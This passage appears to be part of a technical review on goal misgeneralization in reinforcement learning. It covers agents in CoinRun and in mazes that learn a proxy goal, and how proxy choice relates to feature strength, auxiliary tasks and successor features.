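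Brown and Young summarized their agents with a model much like the two-feature calculation in the theory section. Each colour and shape has a strength, and training on an object divides its value between its features in proportion to the squares of their strengths. The fitted squares are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If we ignore smaller interactions between features, a red cross should get about two-thirds of its value from its shape, and a red diamond about 56% of its value from its colour. This matches what the two agents did. The model uses 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 agents, and it correctly identifies the preferred object in about 88% of cases that aren't near-ties. It does almost as well on training sequences left out of the fitting.

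This suggests that feature strengths can predict which goal an agent will learn from a reward. However, Brown and Young inferred the strengths from the behaviour of trained agents. A prediction from pretrained features would require measuring the strengths in a network before reward training, which they did not do.

Many of the agents trained on one object and then on another, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to pretraining. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. Another, which trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, valued crosses much less and red more than an agent that trained only on red crosses, even though crosses were the strongest feature of all. It could already find red crosses by their color, so learning their shape would have helped it little. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*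 and have long observed it in animals that learn to associate a signal with food.

Both agents had the same final reward, but they learned different goals because one had trained on something else first, which supports the tie-breaker reading. But the earlier training also used rewards, so it taught the agent to *pursue* red objects as well as to detect them. Pretraining a network to predict images would give it features without such a goal, and the effect might be weaker. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. The seed had a large effect on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than these individual examples. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full one, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

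### Inside the maze agent

An agent can also learn more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares in the upper right corner. The researchers collected 5,239 runs in new mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, so the agent had to choose between them.

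The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or the fork in the path. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent whose only goal was to get cheese quickly, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have triggered the pursuit. Agents trained with the cheese in a region only one or two squares wide did not pursue it outside the corner area.

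Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represented the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those the network produced for another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese influenced the agent more, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese's location.

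The agent therefore represented the cheese and used that information, but often went to the corner. A successful probe for cheese would not have revealed whether the agent would pursue the cheese or the corner in a given maze. These features also developed during reward training, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the agent's goals before that training.

### How much contrary evidence it takes

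Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the amount of contrary evidence needed depends on the proxy, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough. They trained agents from scratch in three simple grid mazes and varied the share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents kept going to the corner until these levels made up about 10% of training. The keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered the requirement slightly.

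These agents had no pretraining, so differences in how much contrary evidence models need don't by themselves support the threshold reading. An experiment that compares thresholds therefore has to vary only the pretraining and keep the proxy and training levels the same for every model.

### Remedies and what they add

Each proposed remedy adds something to ordinary reward training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a method that searches for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret exactly where the proxy fails, so these rare levels become common in training. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated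 them, but it required knowing the best possible score for each level.

The best possible score in a level is usually unknown. In the keys-and-chests game, a version of the method that estimated it from the agent's own best attempts did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely score well by chance when there are few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible score. The method also can't find informative levels if the original set contains none, unless it can create them by editing other levels. The reward has to be correct in those levels, because it supplies the information about the right goal and the method only emphasizes it.

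Another approach is to keep more than one interpretation of the reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, but gave it no rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end of the level. A "prudent" agent then pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis, and the agent trained further on that one alone.

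| Agent | What it had beyond the original rewards | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | Nothing (no training) | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | Unlabelled images from the new levels | 65.42% |
| Agent with the chosen hypothesis | The same images and one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels. They think the standard agent beat the fixed rule only because it was better at avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, they show the standard agent jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the improved agent turned back to get the coin. They give no score for an agent trained with rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained. Still, the algorithm learned to recognize the coin as a possible goal using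 rewards only from levels where the coin was at the end, even though ordinary training had produced an agent that ran past it.

A third remedy uses a pretrained model to supervise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained the maze agent for two-thirds of the usual time, then showed 300 of its runs to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4's response mentioned that the agent might be confusing the cheese with its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on its answers and used that model to reward the agent for the rest of its training in the original mazes.

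They tested this with corner regions from 1 to 10 squares wide. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere for seven of the ten widths, with the largest gain at a width of four. There was no gain at a width of one, where the cheese never left the corner. The new reward could distinguish cheese from corner, but the agent never trained in a maze where the two were in different places. A reward that distinguishes two goals helps the agent learn the right one only if training also includes situations where those goals require different behavior.

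GPT-4 was much better at judging the agent's runs than at solving mazes. It correctly classified whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, half of which did, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes. The prompt specified that the mouse should get to the cheese, so GPT-4 did not have to guess what the designers wanted. Pretraining helped by allowing the supervisor to apply this stated goal to new situations, but the agent's own features still came from reward training alone.

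### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tested which proxy an agent learns when it starts from a pretrained *encoder*, a network that has already learned to turn images into features. They do show that agents without pretraining can still consistently prefer one goal over another that earns the same reward. The architecture, the way the network receives its input, the backgrounds, the order of training and the random seed can all produce or change such a preference, so pretraining is at most one source of it.

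An experiment to measure how much pretraining affects which proxy an agent learns would need a control group with the same architecture and training levels but random initial weights. Both groups would need many seeds. Two agents trained by the same procedure can prefer opposite objects, so a difference between one pretrained agent and one trained from scratch could easily be due to chance.

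## Auxiliary tasks: features shaped by goals other than the reward

An *auxiliary task* is an extra prediction problem that an agent learns alongside its main task, usually to improve its features. It changes what the network represents without changing the reward. Researchers could therefore train two agents on the same levels with the same reward but different auxiliary tasks, and test whether the agents learn different goals.

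The network has a shared encoder, which turns the screen into features, and several *heads*, which each use those features for a different purpose. One head chooses actions and another estimates value. An auxiliary head predicts something else, such as whether an enemy is on the screen. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total error that training reduces as

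L = L_RL + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_RL is the error on the main task, L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the auxiliary heads, and the designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Each head is trained only on its own error, but the encoder receives gradients from all the heads. If a feature helps predict enemies but has no effect on reward, the auxiliary task strengthens it and the main task does not change it. The auxiliary heads aren't used to choose actions, so designers can remove them after training.

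Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, distinguish two ways an auxiliary task can help. The extra gradients may lead the network to the same features sooner, or to different features. Learning different features is more likely to change an agent's goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a comparison in which agents that had to predict depth did significantly better than agents that received a depth map as an extra input. The agents given the map already had the depth information, so the benefit seems to come from how predicting depth affected the features.

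### The UNREAL agent

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, made the approach popular with an agent called UNREAL. They started from a standard actor-critic agent with a memory and added three tasks:

- *Pixel control* divides the middle of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid. For each cell, the network learns which actions would change its pixels the most. The agent never acts on these lessons, which serve only to shape its features.
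- *Reward prediction* shows the network three frames and asks whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples end in a reward, although rewards are rare in the game.
- *Value replay* trains the critic again on recent experience.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the agent without auxiliary tasks. The median rose from 45% to 92%. UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to match the other agent's best score. On 57 Atari games, it averaged 880% of the human score, with a median of 250%. The averages come from the best three of many runs with different settings, so they don't show how much individual agents varied.

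On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues had the network reconstruct its input image as an auxiliary task. The agent learned faster at first but ended with a lower score than it reached with no auxiliary task. Predicting pixel changes worked better, and learning to control them worked best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction puts too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely visible. In the largest mazes used to test colour against shape, a network could ignore the object completely and still reconstruct 99.9% of the image.

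None of UNREAL's tasks would clearly favour the coin over the end wall in CoinRun. Reward prediction and value replay only reuse experience in which the coin is at the wall. Pixel control ignores the reward, but *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that giving pixel control too much weight biases features towards whatever changes pixel intensity the most. That could favour a moving monster over a motionless coin.

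In a Labyrinth level where agents tag opponents with a laser, the game gave the opponents random colours and textures so that agents could not rely on colour as a proxy for an opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test whether an auxiliary task could also prevent agents from relying on colour in a level where colours were fixed.

### How value prediction shapes features

In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) worked out how such predictions affect features in a simplified model. The environment has a finite number of states, and each state's features form one row of a table Φ. A weight vector w turns the features into value estimates, V = Φw. The matrix P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and R holds the expected rewards.

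In *temporal-difference learning*, the agent moves its estimate for a state towards the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The error is

δ = R + γPV − V

and the features and weights change at the rates

dΦ/dt = α·δ·wᵀ and dw/dt = β·Φᵀ·δ

where α and β are learning rates. The first equation explains why rare rewards leave features poorly shaped. An agent that has never found a reward can predict a value of zero everywhere by making w close to zero. But the features change in proportion to w, so they then stop changing too.

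Value learning can pick up the structure of an environment even when there is no reward. If the agent learns a table of values directly, without features, its estimate V_t approaches the true value V^π as follows:

V_t − V^π = exp(−t(I − γP))·(V₀ − V^π)

Different parts of the error shrink at different speeds, which depend on the *eigenvectors* of P. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the states that is only multiplied by a number λ when each state's value is replaced by the average over the states that come next. The error in each pattern shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ, so it lasts longest in patterns with λ close to 1, which barely change from one step to the next.

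Suppose an environment has two rooms with two spots in each. At each step the agent has a 95% chance of staying in its room and otherwise switches rooms, then lands on either spot with equal probability. The pattern "the same value everywhere" has λ = 1, the difference between the rooms has λ = 0.9, and differences between spots within a room have λ = 0. With γ = 0.99, after ten units of time about 90% of the error in the shared value remains, 34% of the error in the difference between rooms, and less than 0.01% of the error in the differences between spots. The remaining error therefore varies between rooms but is nearly the same at both spots within a room.

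Lyle and Rowland then added many heads that all predict the same value from shared features, each with its own random weights, which stay fixed. As the number of heads grows and there is no reward, the features follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

They come to line up with the persistent patterns, but they also shrink towards zero. To prevent this, each head can instead predict the value of its own randomly generated reward, a task called *random cumulants*. There is then always something to predict, and the features approach

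Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹Z

where Z is a table of random numbers. The inverse multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 − γλ), which is 100, 9.2 and 1 for the three kinds of pattern in the two-room example. Features that distinguish the rooms therefore end up about nine times as strong as features that distinguish spots.

This suggests that even random predictions are not neutral between goals. In the two-feature calculation, influence depends on the square of a feature's strength, so a roughly ninefold difference in strength would mean about an 84-fold difference in influence. If either the proxy or the target persists for many steps while the other comes and goes, the persistent one could gain a large advantage. However, Lyle and Rowland did not study competing goals, and their model can't settle the matter because it gives each state its own row in the table. It therefore doesn't describe what features the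 network would compute for a new state, where the coin and the wall are apart.

The fixed weights are another simplification. When the weights could learn in a small world of four rooms, a feature first resembled a smooth, persistent pattern and later changed into one that alternated sharply between neighbouring states.

They also tested the idea on Atari games by adding different auxiliary tasks to a standard value-learning agent. Random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, including in *Montezuma's Revenge* and a version of *Pong* that hid the negative rewards. To the researchers' surprise, random cumulants also helped in games with frequent rewards, although learning was unstable in *Seaquest*. The researchers tried to make three other games sparse in the same way, but no agent learned to play them. The results support the prediction about sparse rewards, but game scores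 don't show which features the agents used.

Later theory suggests that sparse rewards are a less severe problem once an agent has found some reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, analysed small networks in artificial environments with several stages. They proved that a rough value estimate for one stage can train useful features for the stage before it, even if that earlier stage has no reward. In one update, training the features and the head together produced a response to the relevant signal 2(d + 1) times as large as training the head alone, where d is the number of inputs (22 times as large with ten inputs). The proof requires the later estimate to contain a strong enough signal, so an agent that has found no reward has nothing to pass back. An ambiguous reward also makes the signal passed back ambiguous.

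Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, reports that during reinforcement learning networks can gradually lose their ability to fit new targets, and that unstructured targets early in training make agents prone to memorization.

### When auxiliary tasks help and when they hurt

A value prediction is always made for a particular policy, since what an agent will encounter depends on how it acts. In *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared four policies in two simple control problems and two grid worlds: acting at random, usually repeating the last action, following the main task's policy, and acting *greedily* to maximize the predicted signal. For each policy, networks predicted either future observations or changes in observations. The researchers then fixed the features and trained a new network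 on the main task 30 times.

Nearly all the auxiliary tasks sped up learning compared with no pretraining. When the networks predicted changes, the greedy policy usually helped the most, which fits UNREAL's success with pixel control. The main task's own policy was often among the least useful. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm above a bar, learning was slower with it than with no pretraining. Rafiee and colleagues leave the reason open. Each network also learned from experience gathered by the policies it was predicting, so the differences might come from the data as much as from the predictions.

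Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained agents to reach one place in a maze using nine auxiliary tasks, which produced 150 representations. They then froze each representation and trained new agents on it to reach 173 other places. With the most common type of network unit, many auxiliary tasks did no better than learning from scratch, and features learned without any auxiliary task did worse. Switching to units that keep most features inactive at any moment made more difference than any auxiliary task.

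None of these representations transferred successfully when the new agent could only use a weighted sum of the features. Agents that passed the same features through more layers did much better. Features can therefore contain useful information that a weighted sum can't extract, so a linear probe might underestimate a feature that a deeper network will use.

The weight of an auxiliary task also matters. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal had agents in a 3D shooting game predict future images over different timescales. Too much or too little weight on this task lowered the score, and the best weight differed between game scenarios. They expected longer timescales to work better but found no clear pattern. Individual runs tended either to keep improving or to stall early. In one set of runs without an auxiliary task, six of ten stalled, so the average described neither group well.

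Echchahed and Castro note that no general theory guarantees that an auxiliary task will help the main one. Training a network to predict its own next features can fail completely if nothing ties those features to the environment, because the network can make every prediction correct by giving all observations the same features. Designers still use auxiliary tasks when rewards are sparse, as in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), auxiliary tasks help most when they require information that matters for the main task and is missing from the current observation. By that standard, predicting the coin in the original CoinRun levels would be a poor choice, since the coin is easy to see and the agent can earn the reward without noticing it.

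### From learning speed to goals

These studies measured how fast agents learned or how much reward they earned, not which of two equally rewarded goals they would choose. Even Wang and colleagues, who moved the goal, gave the agents a new reward that identified its new location.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) come closer in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained two networks, with the same architecture up to the output heads, to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action. The other used PPO, which trains the policy directly and learns values mainly to help with that. The DQN network learned similar features for places made equivalent by the maze's symmetry, while the PPO network learned similar features for places with the same best move. A third algorithm, which learns values like DQN but collects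 data as PPO does, gave the DQN pattern, so the difference probably came from what the networks were learning to compute.

The critic in PPO is much like an auxiliary task, since it shares an encoder with the actor and supplies extra gradients. Halvagal and colleagues found that the actor's gradients dominated, which may help to explain results in CoinRun. When the coin is always at the end, the best move is usually to the right whether or not the coin is visible, so encoding the coin would rarely help the actor choose a move. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained CoinRun agents with PPO and found signs that their internal state did not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agents may have kept some trace of it, since the coin seemed to influence them a little.

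Halvagal and colleagues also moved networks from one Atari game to another. DQN usually benefited and PPO mostly did not, but each result is an average over only three seeds. They note that this is a correlation, and that a causal test, which they have not yet run, would add to PPO an auxiliary task that makes it represent the symmetry.

Other studies reduced reliance on proxies in different ways. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examined false associations that arise because an agent's own habits determine what it sees. Training on an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, gives less weight to habitual actions and improved performance away from the agent's usual routes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained to balance a pole on a cart. Some received only the inputs that affect the task, while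 others also received misleading inputs and came to rely on them. The second group did worse when random noise replaced the misleading inputs. This shows that access to features matters, but noise can make an agent fail to balance the pole even if it hasn't learned a different goal.

### An experiment that would test the goal

None of these studies varied the auxiliary task and then separated a target from a proxy. A version of CoinRun could do so. All agents would earn rewards only in levels with the coin at the end, and the groups would differ only in their auxiliary head.

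Training an auxiliary head to detect the coin in those same levels would not be enough, because the head could give the right answer by detecting the end wall. It would also need pictures in which the coin is away from the wall. Every group could receive the same recorded pictures from levels with randomly placed coins, with only the auxiliary heads learning from them. If the actor and critic also trained on these pictures with the reward set to zero, they might learn that coins are worthless.

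| Group | What the auxiliary head predicts from the recorded pictures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Position of the coin | Strengthens the target feature |
| Wall | Position of the end wall | Strengthens the proxy feature |
| Both | Positions of the coin and the wall | Tests which wins when both are easy to detect |
| Monsters | Positions of the monsters | Controls for extra training and better general vision |
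| None | Nothing | Gives the ordinary result |

Researchers could first train agents on the auxiliary tasks alone, measure the strengths of the two features, and predict each group's behaviour. They could then start reward training with the auxiliary tasks still running. In the two-feature calculation, with the wall's strength fixed at 1, the predicted response to the coin alone is 0.1 when the coin's strength is 1/3, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.8 when it is 2. Varying the weight λ on the coin task would show whether real agents follow such a curve.

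The final test would need to separate an agent's choice of object from luck and skill. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, even an agent that always moved right often got the coin, so collecting it isn't good evidence that an agent is pursuing it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem in their small mazes by ending the episode when the agent touched either object. Their trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object and random agents about 96, so the number of steps shows whether an agent is competent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured performance on ordinary levels and success at the proxy goal separately from the true reward, to check that agents with low true reward were pursuing the proxy and had not lost their skill.

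With 100 seeds per group, a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of agents that prefer the coin would be more than three times its standard error. The researchers could then test the threshold reading by repeating the experiment with the coin placed away from the end in 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10% of rewarded levels. If that reading is right, the wall group should need more of these levels than the coin group before it stops pursuing the wall.

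The coin group might also represent the coin well and still run past it, much as the maze agent often represented the cheese and went to the corner. A sixth group could test whether representing how to get the coin matters more than detecting it. Its auxiliary head would learn which actions lead to the coin, as pixel control learns which actions change the screen, but it would not choose the agent's actions. Training it would require recordings of actions as well as pictures. If only this group went for the coin, examining which objects a network can detect before reward training would not be enough to predict its goal.

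## Successor features: reusing one representation for new rewards

An agent built on *successor features* learns to predict what it will encounter if it behaves in a certain way, and separately learns how much reward each of those things brings. Most agents learn the two together. When the reward changes, only the second part has to be relearned immediately. Researchers can use this separation to distinguish what a representation contributes to an agent's goal from what only the reward can supply.

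### Predicting what comes next

Dayan (1993) argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that an agent should generalize between two situations to the extent that they lead to similar situations. His *successor representation* describes each state by how often the agent will visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less.

In a corridor where the agent always moves one square to the right, with a discount of 0.9, the entries from the first square are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for squares one to four. If the fourth square holds a reward of 10, the first square has a value of 7.3. If the reward moves to the third square, the value becomes 8.1, and the agent can calculate this without walking the corridor again.

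With P for the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and R for the rewards, the representation M and the values V are

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ and V = MR

In Lyle and Rowland's analysis of auxiliary tasks, features trained to predict random rewards approached a random mixture of the columns of the same inverse.

A table with an entry for every pair of states is impossible when each state is an image. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features φ, such as "touching a coin", and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. Substituting this into the definition of value gives

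V = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ·w

The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter. They depend on the policy and on how the environment works, while only the weights w are specific to the reward. An agent can learn ψ with any method for learning value functions, by treating each feature as a reward.

Learning ψ instead of values makes a difference to an agent's value estimates only when the reward changes. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning successor features gives exactly the same sequence of value estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning on the same experience. The result holds if the features are fixed, the estimates are weighted sums of them, both methods start from matching estimates,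 and w is correct.

### Choosing among stored policies

Suppose the agent has learned several policies for earlier rewards and stored the successor features of each. Given new weights w, it can score every stored policy by multiplying. Let ψᵢ(s, a) be the features it expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows policy i. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

max over i of ψᵢ(s, a)·w

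It makes this choice at every step, so it can switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues call the method *generalized policy improvement*. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy in every situation, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the value estimates are wrong by up to ε.

A second theorem compares the agent with the best policy possible for the new reward. If the estimates are exact, the shortfall is at most

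2/(1 − γ) × φₘₐₓ × (distance from w to the nearest w the agent has trained on)

where φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature vector. This formalizes the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one, but the guarantee is loose. With γ at 0.9 and φₘₐₓ at 1, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 apart, so the theorem allows a shortfall of about 14 in a game where the agent can earn at most 1. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, the new weights would have to lie within 0.005 of old ones.

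In practice the method did much better than that. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a four-room building, where an agent collected three kinds of objects on its way to a goal. The rewards for the three kinds changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 random combinations. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

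In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. The researchers had chosen the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the representation already contained every goal they later tested.

### The coin and the wall

Suppose one feature in CoinRun is touching the coin and the other is touching the end wall. The two always occurred together in the original training, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the reward perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5).

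In a new level, the agent starts 2 steps from the coin and 5 steps from the wall, in opposite directions, and the level ends when it touches either. The discounted value of touching the coin is 0.9² = 0.81, and that of touching the wall is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the agent has a stored policy for reaching each object, the successor features are (0.81, 0) for the coin policy and (0, 0.59) for the wall policy.

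| Weights (coin, wall) | Value of the coin policy | Value of the wall policy | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.81 | 0 | the coin |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.59 | the wall |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.30 | the coin |

The successor features are the same in every row. They represent the two candidate goals separately without favouring either, so the agent's choice depends on the weights it learned. This level can't distinguish an agent that puts weight only on coins from one that weights coins and walls equally. If the distances were swapped, the first agent would still go to the coin, but the second would go to the wall.

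The features can still influence the weights, and this is the simplest case of the tie-breaker reading. Agents usually learn w by gradient descent. Starting from zero, this gives the minimum-norm solution described in the theory section, which divides the credit in proportion to the square of each feature's strength. In the new level, the agent goes to the coin if the coin gets more than 42% of the credit, which happens if its feature is at least 85% as strong as the wall's. If the coin's feature is only a third as strong, the coin gets 10% and the agent goes to the wall.

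Contrary examples shift the credit to the coin, immediately if the agent solves for the weights exactly and gradually if it learns in small steps. With the faint coin feature, 1% contrary examples and a step size of 0.1, the agent switches to the coin after about 4,400 steps in this level and about 7,600 in the level with the distances swapped. Between those points, it would go to the coin in this level and to the wall in the swapped one, so a threshold measured in one kind of test level may not hold in another.

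### When the features come from rewards

The example assumed that the coin and the wall had separate features. Designers often have no list of features to give the agent, so it has to learn φ, usually from the rewards of earlier tasks. In the four-room experiment, one version of the agent learned its features from data on the first 20 tasks, whose random rewards had separated the three kinds of object. It reached good performance faster than the version with perfect features, perhaps because the learned features were active in more places and gave it more to learn from.

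In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) simplified this by using the rewards of a few base tasks directly as the features. If four tasks each reward one kind of object, a weighted sum of their rewards can express any combination. They tested this in a 3D room with four kinds of object, which the agent saw only as first-person images. The agent performed well on new combinations almost immediately, because it only had to estimate the weights w. It also handled tasks in which some objects carried a penalty, although it had previously encountered only positive rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents took far longer to learn the new tasks, but in some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed it.

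The researchers then changed the base tasks so that two of the four kinds of object always earned the same reward. The resulting features could not express a task in which those two kinds had different rewards, even though the agent could tell them apart. Performance on such tasks sometimes fell, but the effect was generally not strong. This agrees with a broader theorem in the same work, which covers rewards outside the *span* of the features, meaning rewards that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. For these rewards, the theorem's bound on the possible shortfall includes an added term for the distance between the true reward and the nearest one the features can express. A modest drop in total reward doesn't show how often the agent collected the wrong one of the two kinds.

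In the original CoinRun levels, the same procedure would produce a single feature, "reward here". It would still be unclear whether that feature would respond to a lone coin or to a bare wall in a new level. Successor features keep two goals distinct only if the earlier tasks or the designer already distinguished them.

### When the stored policies are the wrong ones

An agent can have the right features and weights and still lack a useful policy. Barreto and colleagues give the example of base tasks in which every object carries a penalty. The rewards for these tasks span the same space as before, but the best policy in every task is to stand still, so the agent has no useful policies to combine when a new task rewards collecting objects. They say it is an open question which set of policies would serve well for all rewards.

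The coin example also depended on a stored policy for the coin. An agent trained only in the original levels would have one policy, which runs to the wall. If the coin were two steps behind it, every action would have a value of zero even under the correct weights (1, 0), because after a single step back the old policy would lead away from the coin again. The agent would take the coin only if it were one step away or on the route to the wall. To an observer, the agent would seem to have the wrong goal, but its weights would be right and it would lack the skill of reaching the coin.

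Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that carried over one set of successor features each time its goal changed and kept adjusting it. The goal rotated through the four corners of a 10 × 10 grid. The agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for an otherwise identical agent that learned values directly. Both agents returned to random exploration after each change of goal and then gradually reduced it.

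When the researchers instead kept the share of random actions at 30% throughout, the agent with successor features learned the first goal and then kept the same behaviour after the goal moved. It ran out of time on the later goals and succeeded again only when a goal like the first one came back. More exploration was enough to remove this problem with the same kind of grid, features and rewards, so the failure is weaker evidence for the fixed-outcome reading than it looks. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failure to ψ's dependence on the policy. If the best action changes at one place, the successor features change at every place that leads to it. They conclude that successor features transfer poorly between tasks with different best policies. That criticism applies most directly to an agent that reuses a single ψ as its starting point, and less to one that stores a separate ψ for each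 of many policies.

All of this assumes that the environment's *dynamics* stay the same, meaning that each action still leads to the same results. If someone adds a wall to the building, the old ψ counts features along routes that no longer exist. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the differences in transition probabilities and rewards. The paper proposes treating the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and correcting them with fresh experience. This method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's tests, but it assumes that the two environments are fairly similar.

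### Predicting rewards or only the best action

Lehnert and his co-workers wanted to transfer something more durable, so they proposed reusing only the knowledge of which situations are equivalent and relearning everything else. How well this works depends on how "equivalent" is defined.

Their standard example is a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. The rows make no difference, so a representation can merge the three squares in each column and keep three states instead of nine. This representation is *reward-predictive* because knowing which of the three states the agent starts in is enough to predict the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. A *reward-maximizing* representation only has to support the best behaviour. Moving right is always best here, so it can merge all nine squares into one state.

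Both representations are good enough for this task. But if the reward moves to the middle column, an agent with the second one can't tell whether to go left or right. The original CoinRun levels resemble this grid, so an agent that kept only the information it needed for those levels would have to build new features before it could learn from any reward to turn back for a coin.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of representation without relying on any particular learning algorithm. For tasks with nine states, they scored all 21,147 possible ways of grouping the states on one task, once by how much reward an agent using the grouping could earn and once by how accurately the grouping predicted sequences of rewards. They then tested the top 5% by each score on tasks with different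 rewards and dynamics. Agents using the groupings chosen for accurate prediction earned more reward on average in all three families of tasks. The advantage shrank in mazes when the researchers allowed only three groups, because an agent needs to know its position in a maze and any such grouping hides it.

They also built sequences of 20 tasks from two hidden groupings. An agent that looked for reward-predictive groupings found both and reused them. An agent that looked for reward-maximizing ones needed at least four or five to do equally well, and with some settings it stored a new one for almost every task.

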